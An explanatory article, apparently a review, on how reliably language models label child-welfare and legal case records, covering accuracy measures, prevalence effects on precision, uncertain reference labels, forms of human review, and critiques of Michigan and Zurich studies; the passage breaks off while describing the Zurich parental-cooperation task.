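# Language models that label social-service and legal case records: how reliable they are and what human review adds

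## What it means to label a case record, and how accuracy is measured

A case record is a document that an agency or court keeps about a person, family, claim or dispute, such as a child-protection investigation summary, an asylum interview transcript, a police incident narrative or a judge's opinion. Most of the information is in ordinary prose, which a database can store but cannot easily count or sort. To use it, someone has to read each record and assign it a label, a category from a fixed list, such as "domestic violence present" or "claim allowed". Agencies, courts and researchers now use large language models for some of this reading. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions.

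The main attraction of labeling case records with a language model is speed. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, estimate that people who spend three minutes on each record would need 12,500 hours to classify 250,000 child-welfare records. A small model on one workstation needs about 292 hours. It is harder to determine how often the labels are wrong and what a given error rate means for the people in the records.

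### What case records contain

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large child-welfare agency in Canada and obtained its files on 720 families. The files held 52,748 case notes, an average of 73 per family, and 1,213 service plans. A service plan sets goals for a family and lists activities meant to achieve them. Case notes record what happens afterwards, such as home visits, phone calls, emails, and conversations with doctors and lawyers. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) points out that case notes can also serve as evidence in legal proceedings.

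Much of what a caseworker writes down is second-hand. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how alcohol appears in investigation summaries: a father was drunk during the home visit, a mother reports that he drinks a six-pack every night, and a parent denies drinking. The caseworker saw the first but heard the second from a family member with a stake in the matter. All three are about alcohol, and a search for the word would not distinguish them. Other passages hedge, as when a neighbour has "concerns" about "possible" drug use.

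Local shorthand also makes records harder to label. Qi and colleagues note that workers may write "fents" or "sobriety struggles" when describing drug use, and that "reunification", "return home" and "family preservation" refer to related outcomes for a child. The phrase "mother's boyfriend" may indicate a source of protection or danger. Style also varies, as experienced workers may write an analysis of several contacts while newer ones keep a chronological log.

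Caseworkers also choose what to record. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024), a study of notes from a US agency, describes one worker who recorded children's emotions when driving them to see their parents and another who recorded only the logistics. Some workers wrote that they had left out details because a criminal investigation was under way. The study also repeats an example from the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, in which one police officer found a house in fair condition with food in it and another found the same house dirty and without food. A label can therefore match the record exactly and still be wrong about the family. Common accuracy measures compare a label with an expert's reading of the record, so they cannot detect errors made by the person who wrote it.

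### How a model assigns a label

A codebook defines in writing when each label applies. A researcher puts the codebook and one record into a prompt, the text a language model receives as input, and the model returns a label. The researcher repeats this for every other record, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

For example, Perron and colleagues published a prompt for identifying which of seven classes of substance a child-welfare summary mentions. For each class, the prompt lists drug names, behaviours, physical evidence and slang. It also gives rules for borderline cases. Tobacco and caffeine never count, a prescription stimulant counts only where the text indicates misuse, and a substance mentioned in connection with treatment or recovery still counts. The model must answer "Present" or "Absent" for each class and copy out one to five short phrases to support each "Present". It returns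 its answers in a fixed format that software can load into a table.

These rules determine much of what a label means. Under the rule on recovery, a parent who attends Alcoholics Anonymous and no longer drinks gets the label "alcohol: present". The model has followed its instructions, but an official who took the label to mean "drinks now" would be mistaken.

The copied phrases let a person check a positive label without reading the whole record. But a phrase can be in the record and have nothing to do with the category, and a model may reword what it copies. Perron and colleagues found about 93% of the phrases word for word in the source. An "Absent" label comes with no phrase, so a person can check it only by reading the record.

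A language model produces its answer by sampling from probable next words, so the same prompt can yield different labels from one run to the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the sampling varies, and researchers usually set it low for this work. To measure the remaining variation, they run the same records twice and report test-retest agreement, the share of records that get the same label both times. High agreement shows that the procedure is stable, but a model that misreads a phrase the same way every time will also score well.

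### Facts, inferences and professional judgements

Some labels record a fact that the text states, such as which parent got custody, and the labeler has to find it. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a study of custody rulings, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 when they extracted awards of custody to the father on appeal, and four runs of a language model reached 0.85 to 0.89. In the more complicated decisions, the human annotators often struggled to keep track of several people and earlier rulings, and the model did better.

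Other labels require the reader to infer an answer by combining clues in the record. Moon and colleagues asked a model whether each case note showed progress on an activity in the family's service plan, for instance that a father should "acquire effective methods for controlling his anger". Notes are unlikely to say this directly. The first author labelled 6,031 notes by hand for comparison. The model's agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, was 0.60 in cases that lasted up to 145 days and 0.40 in cases of 233 to 387 days. It was 0.47 in the longest cases, where children more often lived away from home and the notes were full of court business and referrals. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small and by now old, and stronger models would probably narrow the gap.

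Professional judgements, such as whether a child is safe, whether a plan still suits a family, or whether an asylum claim should succeed, depend on training, on law and on knowledge that the document may not contain. Moon and colleagues describe a parent whose plan called for positive contact with a family member, but who was then under house arrest and could not go to meet the child. The notes stopped mentioning the activity. A model that answers "no progress" is correct, but the answer is of little use because the worker has to decide whether the plan needs rewriting. The study concludes that practitioners would most want help with cases like this, which the tools did not detect.

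*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates objective tasks, which rest on verifiable features of the text, from subjective ones, which require the reader to infer something the text does not show directly. Models come close to human performance on objective tasks and are less consistent on subjective ones. A label's name does not always show which kind of task it involves. "Domestic violence" could mean that the record mentions an assault, that violence is probably going on, or that the family needs a service because of it, so a reader needs the codebook to know which meaning applies.

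### The measures

To score a model, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, which people, usually experts, have assigned to the same records. For a label that is either present or absent, every record falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are records that the model marked positive and that really are. False positives (FP) are records it marked positive wrongly. False negatives (FN) are positives it missed, and true negatives (TN) are records it correctly marked negative. The standard measures follow from these counts:

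- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / all records. This is the share of records that really are positive.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). Of the records that really are positive, this is the share the model marked positive. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP). Of the records that really are negative, this is the share the model marked negative.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). Of the records the model marked positive, this is the share that really are.
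- Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of records on which the model's label matches the reference label. Chance agreement is the share expected to match if both sets of labels were assigned at random, each keeping its own overall rate of positives. It equals the share of positives in the model's labels times the share in the reference labels, plus the same product for negatives.

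Recall is calculated only from the real positives, and specificity only from the real negatives. Precision and kappa use both groups, so they change with the share of records that are positive. A model with 95% recall and 95% specificity, tested on 1,000 records of which half are positive, would find 475 of the 500 positives and wrongly mark 25 of the 500 negatives as positive. Its precision would be 475 out of the 500 records marked positive, or 95%. Observed agreement would be 0.95 and chance agreement 0.50, so kappa would be 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

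An agency then runs the model on 100,000 records of which 5% are positive. Of the 5,000 real positives the model finds 4,750. Of the 95,000 negatives it wrongly marks 5%, which is also 4,750. Half of the positive labels are false. Observed agreement is still 0.95, but the model now marks 9.5% of records positive, so chance agreement is 0.095 × 0.05 + 0.905 × 0.95 = 0.8645, and kappa falls to 0.0855 / 0.1355, about 0.63. Nothing about the model has changed. Other prevalences give the following results for the same model on 100,000 records:

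| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 0.26 |

In general, precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)), where p is prevalence. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives this formula for rare events in general. When p is small, precision depends mainly on specificity. To reach 90% precision at 5% prevalence with the same recall, the model would need a specificity of about 99.4%.

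Low prevalence can sharply reduce precision in practice. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that flag faulty citations in research papers. At a realistic prevalence of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4%, so about 24 of every 25 flags were false alarms. The paper also explains that a ranking of tools by recall and specificity carries over from the test to real use because it does not depend on prevalence, but precision does not carry over. The same effect appears in case records, where Perron and colleagues measured a precision of 35% for inhalants, one of their rarest categories.

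Test sets often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives because this makes models easy to compare. Qi and colleagues built theirs this way and warn that the resulting kappas are not comparable with those from records in their natural proportions. Readers therefore need to know the share of positives in the test set to interpret a published kappa.

Some methodologists see the drop in kappa as a defect of the measure. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports a proposal to replace kappa with Gwet's AC1 when categories are very unequal, because kappa can then look misleadingly low. Perron and colleagues publish a prevalence-adjusted kappa beside the ordinary one. For two categories, the adjusted figure is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it is 0.90 in every row of the table, including the row where five in six positive labels are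 false. The fall in ordinary kappa is therefore a useful warning for anyone who will act on the positive labels. Reporting recall, specificity and prevalence separately is better than reporting any single coefficient, because readers can calculate the other measures from them.

### Counting records and acting on one

Researchers use labels to count how many families face a problem. Caseworkers and officials use a label to act on one person's record, as when a caseworker opens an inquiry or an official refuses a claim. The same error rate has different consequences for these two uses.

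In the example above, a raw count gives 9,500 positive records where there are 5,000, an overestimate of 90%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can correct the count using the formula true share = (measured share − f) / (recall − f), where f is the false positive rate (1 − specificity). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends it for estimating how much content on a platform breaks its rules. In the example, the formula gives (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true share. The correction needs a good estimate of f. If the researcher believed f to be 4% when it was really 5%, the corrected share would be about 6%. It also assumes that the error rates are the same for all records. Qi and colleagues point out that social workers describe similar behaviour differently in different demographic groups, so a comparison between such groups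 could be wrong even where the overall total is right.

The formula cannot correct the labels on individual records, because it shows that about half of the 9,500 positive labels are false but not which ones.

Errors can cancel out in a total. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets. One of them, Zephyr, put the share of hate speech at 43.0%, exactly the true share, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. In a sample of 500, that means 68 misses and 68 false alarms, so nearly a third of the tweets it flagged were harmless. Checking only the total would not have revealed these errors. In a collection with less hate speech, the same error rates would have produced an overcount.

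Whether a false positive or a miss does more harm depends on how the label is used. If the label triggers an offer of help, a false positive wastes some staff time, while a miss leaves a family without support. If it ends a benefit or starts an investigation, a false positive harms someone who did nothing to cause the error.

### Why reference labels are uncertain

All of these measures treat the reference label as the truth, but people who label records disagree with one another. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 14 classification tasks from political science. The three authors and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts per task from the same codebook. Agreement among the three people, on a coefficient similar to kappa, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 (no better than chance) for emotive rhetoric.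 The models tended to have difficulty where people did. On the more reliable tasks, a model agreed with one of the three people about 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other and about 66% of the time when they disagreed.

Some of the disagreement came from the codebook. After the three authors wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases in one task, agreement among them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but two small older ones did worse with the longer instructions. The human figures are probably on the low side, since the three had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult texts. Even so, Nakamura and colleagues reasonably object to counting every departure from a human label as the model's mistake.

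Xu and colleagues try to separate the errors due to the model from those due to the task itself. They give the model's instructions to a second pair of human annotators and measure how often these people depart from the reference label. If the people err at rate h and the model at rate m, the method attributes a share h / (h + m) of the model's errors to the task. With h at 10% and m at 15%, it attributes six percentage points of the model's error rate to the task and nine to the model. The study uses ordered categories and does this calculation separately for near misses and for larger errors. The split is more a convention than a measurement, because it would still attribute half of a model's errors to the model even if the model erred exactly as often as careful people.

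People also make errors for reasons other than ambiguity. When positives are rare, labellers grow used to answering "no" and miss more of the real ones, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of medical images. Labellers working under the same conditions tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them may not help. Such misses distort the model's score. Suppose the people who labelled the 100,000 records had overlooked one real positive in ten, and the model was as likely to find those as any others. Then 475 of the model's correct labels would count as false positives, and its measured precision would be 45% instead of the true 50%.

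*Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) argues that a model can match human coders without applying the concept that the codebook defines. The model may rely on words that usually accompany the concept, and then mislabel records from another office or decade.

When some records have no single right label, Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all of these as negative, then all as positive, and reporting both totals. If 3,000 of 100,000 records are clearly positive and 4,000 are ambiguous, the share of positive records is between 3% and 7%.

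### The forms of human review

The most thorough form of review is for a person to read every record. If they must do this before the label takes effect, there is a "human in the loop". Reading every record gives up most of the time the model saved. At three minutes each, 100,000 records take 5,000 hours. The review also works only if reviewers judge each record themselves, and people tend to accept a machine's answer, which psychologists call automation bias.

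Selective review sends some records to people and accepts the model's labels for the rest. The simplest version is to read every record the model marked positive. In the worked example, this means reading 9,500 records over 475 hours. It would remove the false positives if the readers made no mistakes, but it would not find the 250 cases the model missed. Another version selects records on which several models, or several runs of one model, disagree. Nakamura and colleagues found this a useful signal. On their more reliable tasks, disagreement among the 13 models, measured on a scale from 0 to 0.5, averaged 0.075 where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. This method does not catch records that every model mislabels in the same way.

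An audit sample is a random selection of records that people check in order to estimate the error rate of the rest. It corrects hardly any records itself, and what it can estimate depends on which records it is drawn from. A random 400 of the model's positive labels would estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Recall is much harder to audit because the misses are scattered among the negative labels. In the example, there are 250 misses among 90,500 negative labels, so a random 400 of those would contain about one. Perron and colleagues drew 900 records for review, 700 of them from the positive labels, and did not estimate recall for the separate substances.

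In review on appeal, the person whom a label concerns contests it after it has taken effect. This reaches only people who know that the label exists, can find out how to contest it and have a reason to try. People who benefit from an error will not report it, and a family that missed out on help because a model overlooked a sentence in its file is unlikely ever to learn that there was a label to dispute. An agency that judges its system by the number of successful appeals will therefore tend to underestimate its errors, especially those where the model overlooked something in the record.

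## Risk factors in Michigan child-welfare investigations

Michigan caseworkers write a summary of the evidence at the end of each investigation into child abuse or neglect. State policy asks them to mention underlying problems in the family, such as substance abuse or violence in the home, but the state's database has few fields for these problems. Its only indicator of substance abuse comes from a risk-assessment form and covers only the caregiver. In 2018 the state's Auditor General found that mistakes by staff or software had led to improper risk assignments in 37% of cases. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Wayne State University have tried to recover the missing information from the summaries, first with simpler statistical models and later with language models.

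### Classifying summaries before language models

For *Detecting substance-related problems in narrative investigation summaries of child abuse and neglect* (2019), Perron, Victor and colleagues obtained 75,809 summaries from 2015 to 2017, all from cases in which the agency had confirmed maltreatment. Four social-work master's students read 3,094 of them, from all 83 counties, and marked whether each documented a substance-related problem. On 91 summaries that all four read, their agreement was 0.84 on a version of kappa for more than two people. The team set aside 138 of the 3,094 summaries as ambiguous and used the rest to build and test several models.

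The simplest model, a word list, counted phrases such as "getting high", subtracted phrases such as "negative drug test", and marked a summary positive if the result was above zero. On 739 test summaries it found 97% of the positives but also marked 29% of the negatives as positive, and its statewide count was about 50% too high. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned from the students' labels which words go with a positive. It labelled about 93% of summaries correctly and marked about 3% of the negatives as positive, but it missed about 15% of the positives. It labelled the remaining summaries, about 73,000, in 40 minutes, which the team estimated would have taken people 3,500 to 7,000 hours.

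Despite its false alarms, the team thought the word list could be useful when an agency wants to find nearly every case of a rare problem. The agency can use the list to pick out possible cases and have people read only those.

A change in policy may also have made the random forest less accurate. Until 2017 the agency automatically confirmed abuse when an infant tested positive for cannabis. After that, workers had to weigh all the evidence, including how drug use affected parenting, and write more about it. The students' labels showed a rise in substance problems in 2017, but the model's estimate was about 4.5 percentage points lower, a gap that a test on older records would not have revealed. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few summaries written under the new policy, though they could not rule out chance.

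Other researchers have used similar methods. Perron and colleagues cite one study that identified foster children on psychiatric medication from caseworkers' notes with 90% accuracy, and another that identified child abuse from medical records with 80% accuracy. Sokol, Victor and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and context of firearms-related problems in child protective service investigations*, searched the same 75,809 Michigan summaries for firearms-related problems. Researchers began using large language models later. Lukmanjaya, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives*, cite only two studies that had applied them to such narratives, one from a group in Zurich and one from Perron's group. Perron's group found that its models identified substance-related problems with F1 scores of 89% to 95% (F1 combines precision and recall in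 one number).

### Why agencies run models on their own computers

The most capable language models run on the computers of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an agency normally has to send a company its text to use one. Investigation summaries contain names, family histories, and health and school information. Qi and colleagues list three sets of US federal rules that apply: HIPAA for health information, FERPA for education records, and 42 CFR Part 2 for records of treatment for substance use. These rules permit some cloud services. A provider can sign an agreement under HIPAA to protect the data, but the agency usually has to pay for or build a secure hosting environment. The alternative is a local model, which the agency downloads and runs on its own machine so that no text leaves the building.

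Local models also let the agency control which version it uses. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model without notice, leaving the agency with accuracy tests of a model it no longer has. A downloaded model stays the same until the agency replaces it, but the agency still has to repeat its tests from time to time because policies and writing habits change, as the cannabis example shows.

Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025), in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, report that their group routinely categorises batches of 50,000 case notes in 48 hours, work they estimate would take people about 2,000 hours. They use a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of its size) on a secure local server. They recommend that agencies check a sample of the labels against the records before any finding influences a decision. They reject some uses, including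 letting a model decide on its own where a child is placed or who receives benefits.

Privacy measures can make labels less accurate. A Canadian study by Moon and colleagues, which also used a local model, replaced names in the case notes with generic markers. When a service plan required a particular parent to do something, the model tended to count any note in which anybody did it. This was one reason it wrongly marked as relevant 27% of the irrelevant notes in the shortest cases and 47% in cases of 233 to 387 days. Another was that phrases such as "support system" have a narrower meaning in child welfare than in ordinary English. The model also missed about 13% to 15% of the relevant notes, often because it did not connect a hospital's acronym or a term such as "Form 1" with mental-health care.

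Lukmanjaya and colleagues still recommend removing names, in case the data leak. They also advise running the model offline in a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the system), because downloaded software can contain malicious code. Removing names adds less protection when the machine is well isolated, and an agency should test how much accuracy it loses by removing them.

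### Four tests of 500 summaries

Local models are usually much smaller than the ones companies host, so agencies need to know how much accuracy they give up. Qi and colleagues used Michigan investigation summaries from 2016 to 2018 to build four test sets, covering substance-related problems, domestic violence, firearms and opioids. Each set had 250 positive and 250 negative records. They mostly tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each Qwen3 model both in a standard mode, where it answers directly, and with extended reasoning, where it first writes out intermediate steps. They also tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, at three levels of reasoning effort. All the models ran on one workstation with a professional graphics card.

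The table gives kappa for some of these models and the average time per record, which varied between the four tests.

| Model | Substances | Domestic violence | Firearms | Opioids | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, standard | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, reasoning | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, standard | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
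| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 3.2–4.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 4.8–8.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, standard | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 12.2–13.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.2–2.7 |

Reasoning helped the small models most, mainly by reducing false positives. On domestic violence, the hardest label for almost every model, reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's specificity from 0.85 to 0.93. The definition required physical or psychological abuse of a current or former partner that was an active service need at the time of the investigation, so the model had to separate current violence from past violence.

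Qi and colleagues conclude that "bigger models are not better" and recommend the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning as the most effective. Their abstract reports a kappa of 0.93 to 0.96 for this model on substances, firearms and opioids, but their detailed results show 0.89 for firearms. The results support a weaker conclusion, because the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning was about as good on three labels and clearly better on domestic violence, and it took less than half the time. gpt-oss-20b on high effort did at least as well as the recommended model on every label and was faster.

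The paper's comparison of running times has a similar problem. It compares the small model's 292 hours for 250,000 records with at least 2,333 hours for a 32-billion-parameter model. The second figure assumes that a model eight times larger takes eight times as long, but the measured times give about 850 to 950 hours with reasoning and about 100 without it.

The stronger reason to use the small model is its cheaper hardware. It runs on a consumer computer costing $2,000 to $3,000, while the 32-billion-parameter model needs a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. However, the small model is less accurate at labeling domestic violence. On a balanced set, a kappa of 0.74 means about 65 errors in 500 records, compared with about 38 at a kappa of 0.85.

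The published error rates do not agree with the kappas. When half the cases in a set are positive, kappa equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For domestic violence, Qi and colleagues report a sensitivity and specificity of 0.93 each, which implies a kappa of 0.86 and 35 errors. The kappa they report is 0.74, which implies 65 errors. The other labels show smaller gaps in the same direction. The kappas are the more cautious choice because they imply more errors.

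*Benchmarking Local Large Language Models for Child Welfare Text Analysis* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2026), a later conference paper by the same group, covers ten local models and adds housing instability as a fifth label. This label was particularly difficult for the models because the evidence ranges from an explicit mention of homelessness to a passing remark about frequent moves. Models that did well on one label often did poorly on another, so an agency would need to test a model on each label it plans to use.

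### What the test sets leave out

Scores on balanced sets don't show how prevalence affects precision. The effect is small for substance-related problems. The accuracy figures in the 2019 study imply that about 30% of its summaries were positive, and at that rate the 4-billion-parameter model's precision would be 92% to 95%. But if one summary in five documented an active domestic violence need, the model's precision on that label would be between about 63% and 77%, depending on whether the kappa or the published error rates are right.

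The model's accuracy on firearms is harder to assess. It made almost no false positives among 250 negative records, but with a sample that small the true rate could still be about 1.2%. If 2% of summaries involved a firearm, precision could be from about 62% to 100%. A useful test for a rare label needs thousands of negative records.

The opioid and firearm reference labels came from word lists, which is a more serious limitation. For opioids, the researchers searched the summaries for the names of street drugs and medicines, with an error rate of 3%. For firearms, they used a list of gun terms with rules to exclude other meanings, such as Remington as a surname, and about 4% of the matches were false. The language models' scores on these two labels therefore measure how often the models agreed with a word search. If a summary described opioid use in words that were not on the list, a model's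 correct label would have counted as a false positive.

Even a reader who made no mistakes would have disagreed with some of the word list's labels, because about 10 of the 250 firearm positives and 7 or 8 of the opioid positives were probably wrong. The 4-billion-parameter model disagreed with about 12 of the firearm positives and 2 or 3 of the opioid positives. On opioids it agreed with the word list slightly more often than a careful person should have, though with so few records this could be chance. Lukmanjaya and colleagues advise trying simple methods such as word rules before a language model. These two tests could not show whether a language model does better than the word list, which would have scored a kappa of 1.00 because it produced the labels.

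The substance and domestic violence labels give a fairer test because they trace back to social-work students who read the records. On substances, the language model appears to improve on the 2019 random forest. The random forest missed about 15% of positives, while the 4-billion-parameter language model missed about 1% according to its published error rate, or a few percent if the kappa is more reliable. Specificity was about the same for both.

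Two features of the 2019 labels probably made the test easier, however. The coded set left out summaries that the students found ambiguous. The students also counted a summary as negative if cannabis was the only drug it mentioned, because reporting practices varied and the law on medical marijuana was changing. Qi and colleagues defined the label as any current or past use of an intoxicating substance, so the model should mark these summaries positive, contrary to the reference labels. It marked only about 2% of the negatives as positive, which suggests that the test set contained few cannabis-only summaries.

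### Seven categories of substance

Perron and colleagues then studied which substances the summaries mention. Their 2026 study used gpt-oss-20b on records from 2013 to 2024 from an unnamed Midwestern state. The model first decided whether a summary described any substance-related problem. It then labelled the positive summaries for seven substance categories, using the prompt described earlier.

To measure precision, one reviewer checked about 100 positive labels in each category. All the alcohol and opioid labels were correct, as were 99% of the cannabis and stimulant labels and 92% of the sedative labels. Precision was only 56.1% for hallucinogens and 35.0% for inhalants, and Perron and colleagues advise against using these two categories where precision matters.

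The model made these errors when a word associated with the category appeared in another sense. One summary mentioned "acid used to break down crack cocaine for injection", and the model labelled it as a hallucinogen because "acid" is slang for LSD. Another said that "tubes were for inhaling or snorting drugs", and the model labelled it as an inhalant. Inhalants are products such as glue or aerosols whose fumes people breathe in to get high, but these tubes were for cocaine and heroin. Words that can refer to inhalants, such as "gas", "paint" and "spray", also appear often in descriptions of unsafe homes. The model did better when the context was clear, as with a father found unconscious with a can of keyboard cleaner. The reliable categories have more distinctive words, such as "methamphetamine" and "Suboxone", which rarely mean anything else.

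The phrases the model copied as evidence can help a reader spot these errors. The reviewer found that 99% of the phrases copied for alcohol were relevant, compared with 76% for hallucinogens and 59% for inhalants. An official could have rejected both of the labels above by reading only the copied phrases.

The study provides much less evidence about misses. The reviewer's sample included 100 records in which the model had found no substance problem. The researchers searched these for drug names, slang and related behaviour, and used the matches to flag possible misses for the reviewer. This check would not have found misses described only in words outside the search list. In another 100 records, the model had found a substance problem but assigned no specific category. The summaries in 92 of these used only general terms such as "drug use", so the model was right not to name a substance.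 The other 8 were ambiguous.

The study did not check whether records with one substance label should have had a second. For example, the model could easily miss the alcohol label in a summary about heroin that also mentions a father's drinking. The reported kappas of 0.94 to 1.00 for the five good categories do not measure such omissions. Each kappa combines about 100 positive labels with the same 200 records to which the model had given no substance label. Counting all 200 as correct reproduces the published values exactly, so the kappas contain the same information as the precision figures.

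The reviewer also knew the model's answer, and decided whether a positive label was correct by assessing the phrases the model had copied to support it. This arrangement makes automation bias more likely. The 2019 students, by contrast, read summaries that had no label.

### Labels that changed between runs

About 15,000 records happened to appear in two separate extracts from the state's database, so the model labelled them twice with the same prompt and settings. The first stage was very stable, with 99.1% of records getting the same answer. For the substance categories the reported agreement ranged from 97.1% for alcohol and cannabis to 92.1% for stimulants. It is tempting to apply the last figure to all 15,000 records, which would mean nearly 1,200 changed labels. However, the second stage covered only the records with a substance problem, and 7,707 of these were positive both times.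 Among them, 484 stimulant labels changed. (The published percentages also count as disagreements the 136 records on which the first stage changed its answer.)

Agreement rates look high partly because most records have no stimulant label in either run. It is more informative to compare the changes with the number of records that had the label at least once:

| Substance | Records with the label in either run | Labels that changed | Share that changed |
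|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 2,361 | 89 | 4% |
| Cannabis | 4,349 | 91 | 2% |
| Opioids | 1,635 | 250 | 15% |
| Stimulants | 2,131 | 484 | 23% |

Nearly a quarter of the records given a stimulant label in one run did not get it in the other. Perron and colleagues attribute the changes to randomness in how language models generate text, but randomness alone does not explain why stimulant labels changed so much more often than cannabis labels. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it lists pipes as evidence of both cannabis and stimulants, puts MDMA under either stimulants or hallucinogens depending on its effects, and counts prescription stimulants only if the person misused them.

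The changes also allow a rough estimate of the misses, which the study did not measure. When a label changes between runs on the same record, one of the two answers is wrong. The reviewer found 99% of stimulant labels correct, so few of the changes can be false positives, and most must be real mentions that one run missed. The 484 changes average 242 per run, or about 11% of the 2,131 records, so each run missed roughly one stimulant record in ten, in addition to any that both runs missed. The same calculation gives about 8% for opioids and 2% for alcohol. If the true precision for stimulants were 95%, the low end of the study's margin of error, the stimulant figure would fall to about 7%.

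An agency could reduce these misses with little extra work by running the model twice. Positive labels for stimulants and opioids are nearly always right, so the agency could accept any that appear in either run. Alternatively, people could read only the records on which the runs disagree. The four categories in the table had 914 changes in all, so this review would take at most 46 hours at three minutes per record. Neither method would find substances that both runs missed.

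Perron and colleagues suggest using the labels to follow drug trends over time and to study whether placement decisions differ by substance. Comparisons between substances need particular care because the model seems to miss stimulants more often than alcohol, which would put some families affected by stimulants in the comparison group. A label also shows only that a caseworker mentioned something. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023), a study of child-welfare case notes, points out that a worker may record an event, such as a child being bullied at school, simply because it was noteworthy at the time. It also cautions against the language tools that companies are selling to human-services agencies.

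### Whether ambiguous records limit accuracy

Perron and colleagues respond to doubts about the remaining errors by pointing to vague and second-hand passages in the records, about which qualified people may reasonably disagree. They argue that this limits how accurate any method, human or automated, can be, and that a model should be judged by whether it stays within the range of disagreement between qualified people.

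Agreement between two people is a fair standard for judging a model, and the 2019 study gives a rough idea of what level to expect. With about 30% of summaries positive, the students' kappa of 0.84 means that two of them would disagree on about 7% of summaries. They had also set aside about 4% of the summaries as too ambiguous to code. A model that disagrees with one person's labels on 7% of such records is doing about as well as a second person would.

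The argument that vague records limit agreement between careful readers does not explain the errors on inhalants and hallucinogens. Careful readers would agree on whether the passage about acid and crack cocaine described LSD. The argument also fits poorly with the perfect scores for alcohol and opioids, because a reviewer working independently from vague records should have disagreed with at least a few of 200 labels. The scores may be perfect because naming a drug is easier than deciding whether a family has a drug problem, or because the reviewer started from the model's answer. With only one reviewer, the study could not measure how much qualified people disagree. Having a second person label 100 of the 900 records without seeing the model's answers would have provided a first estimate.

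## Parental cooperation in Zurich child-protection reports

*Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks* (Stoll, Perron and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could judge parents' cooperation with child-protection workers from reports written in the Swiss canton of Zurich. Unlike checking whether a report mentions methamphetamine, this takes judgement, because a father may attend every meeting and change nothing at home. The right answer can also change while a case is open, as when a mother misses every appointment in the first year but comes to trust her caseworker in the second.

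In Zurich, child protection authorities, which do the work that child-welfare courts do elsewhere, often appoint a social worker to support a child and family. About every two years, the social worker sends the authority a report covering the child's situation, events since the last report, the views of the child and parents, and recommended next steps. The researchers obtained all 29,770 reports from 12,607 cases between 2008 and 2022. A report averages about 1,300 words. The median case lasted 3.3 years, but the longest fifth averaged about ten years. The agencies' databases have no field for parental cooperation, so studying it requires reading the reports.

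### What the model had to decide

The researchers converted the reports to plain text. A reasoning model then assessed the mother and the father separately in each report, choosing between "lack of cooperation", "cooperation present or emerged" and "no evidence". A second model turned each written answer into a category that a database can store. The researchers then combined the reports in each case and flagged a parent if any report showed a lack of cooperation.

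The prompt defined a lack of cooperation mostly through behaviour, such as ignoring professional instructions, missing agreed appointments or refusing to work with the caseworker. The definition also included a parent who "cannot be motivated to adopt new perspectives", which could describe someone who attends everything but disagrees with the caseworker. Receiving a formal instruction under Article 307 of the Swiss Civil Code, which legally obliges a parent to comply, also counted as a lack of cooperation. Because this criterion depends only on the authority issuing the instruction, a parent who obeys it still meets the definition.

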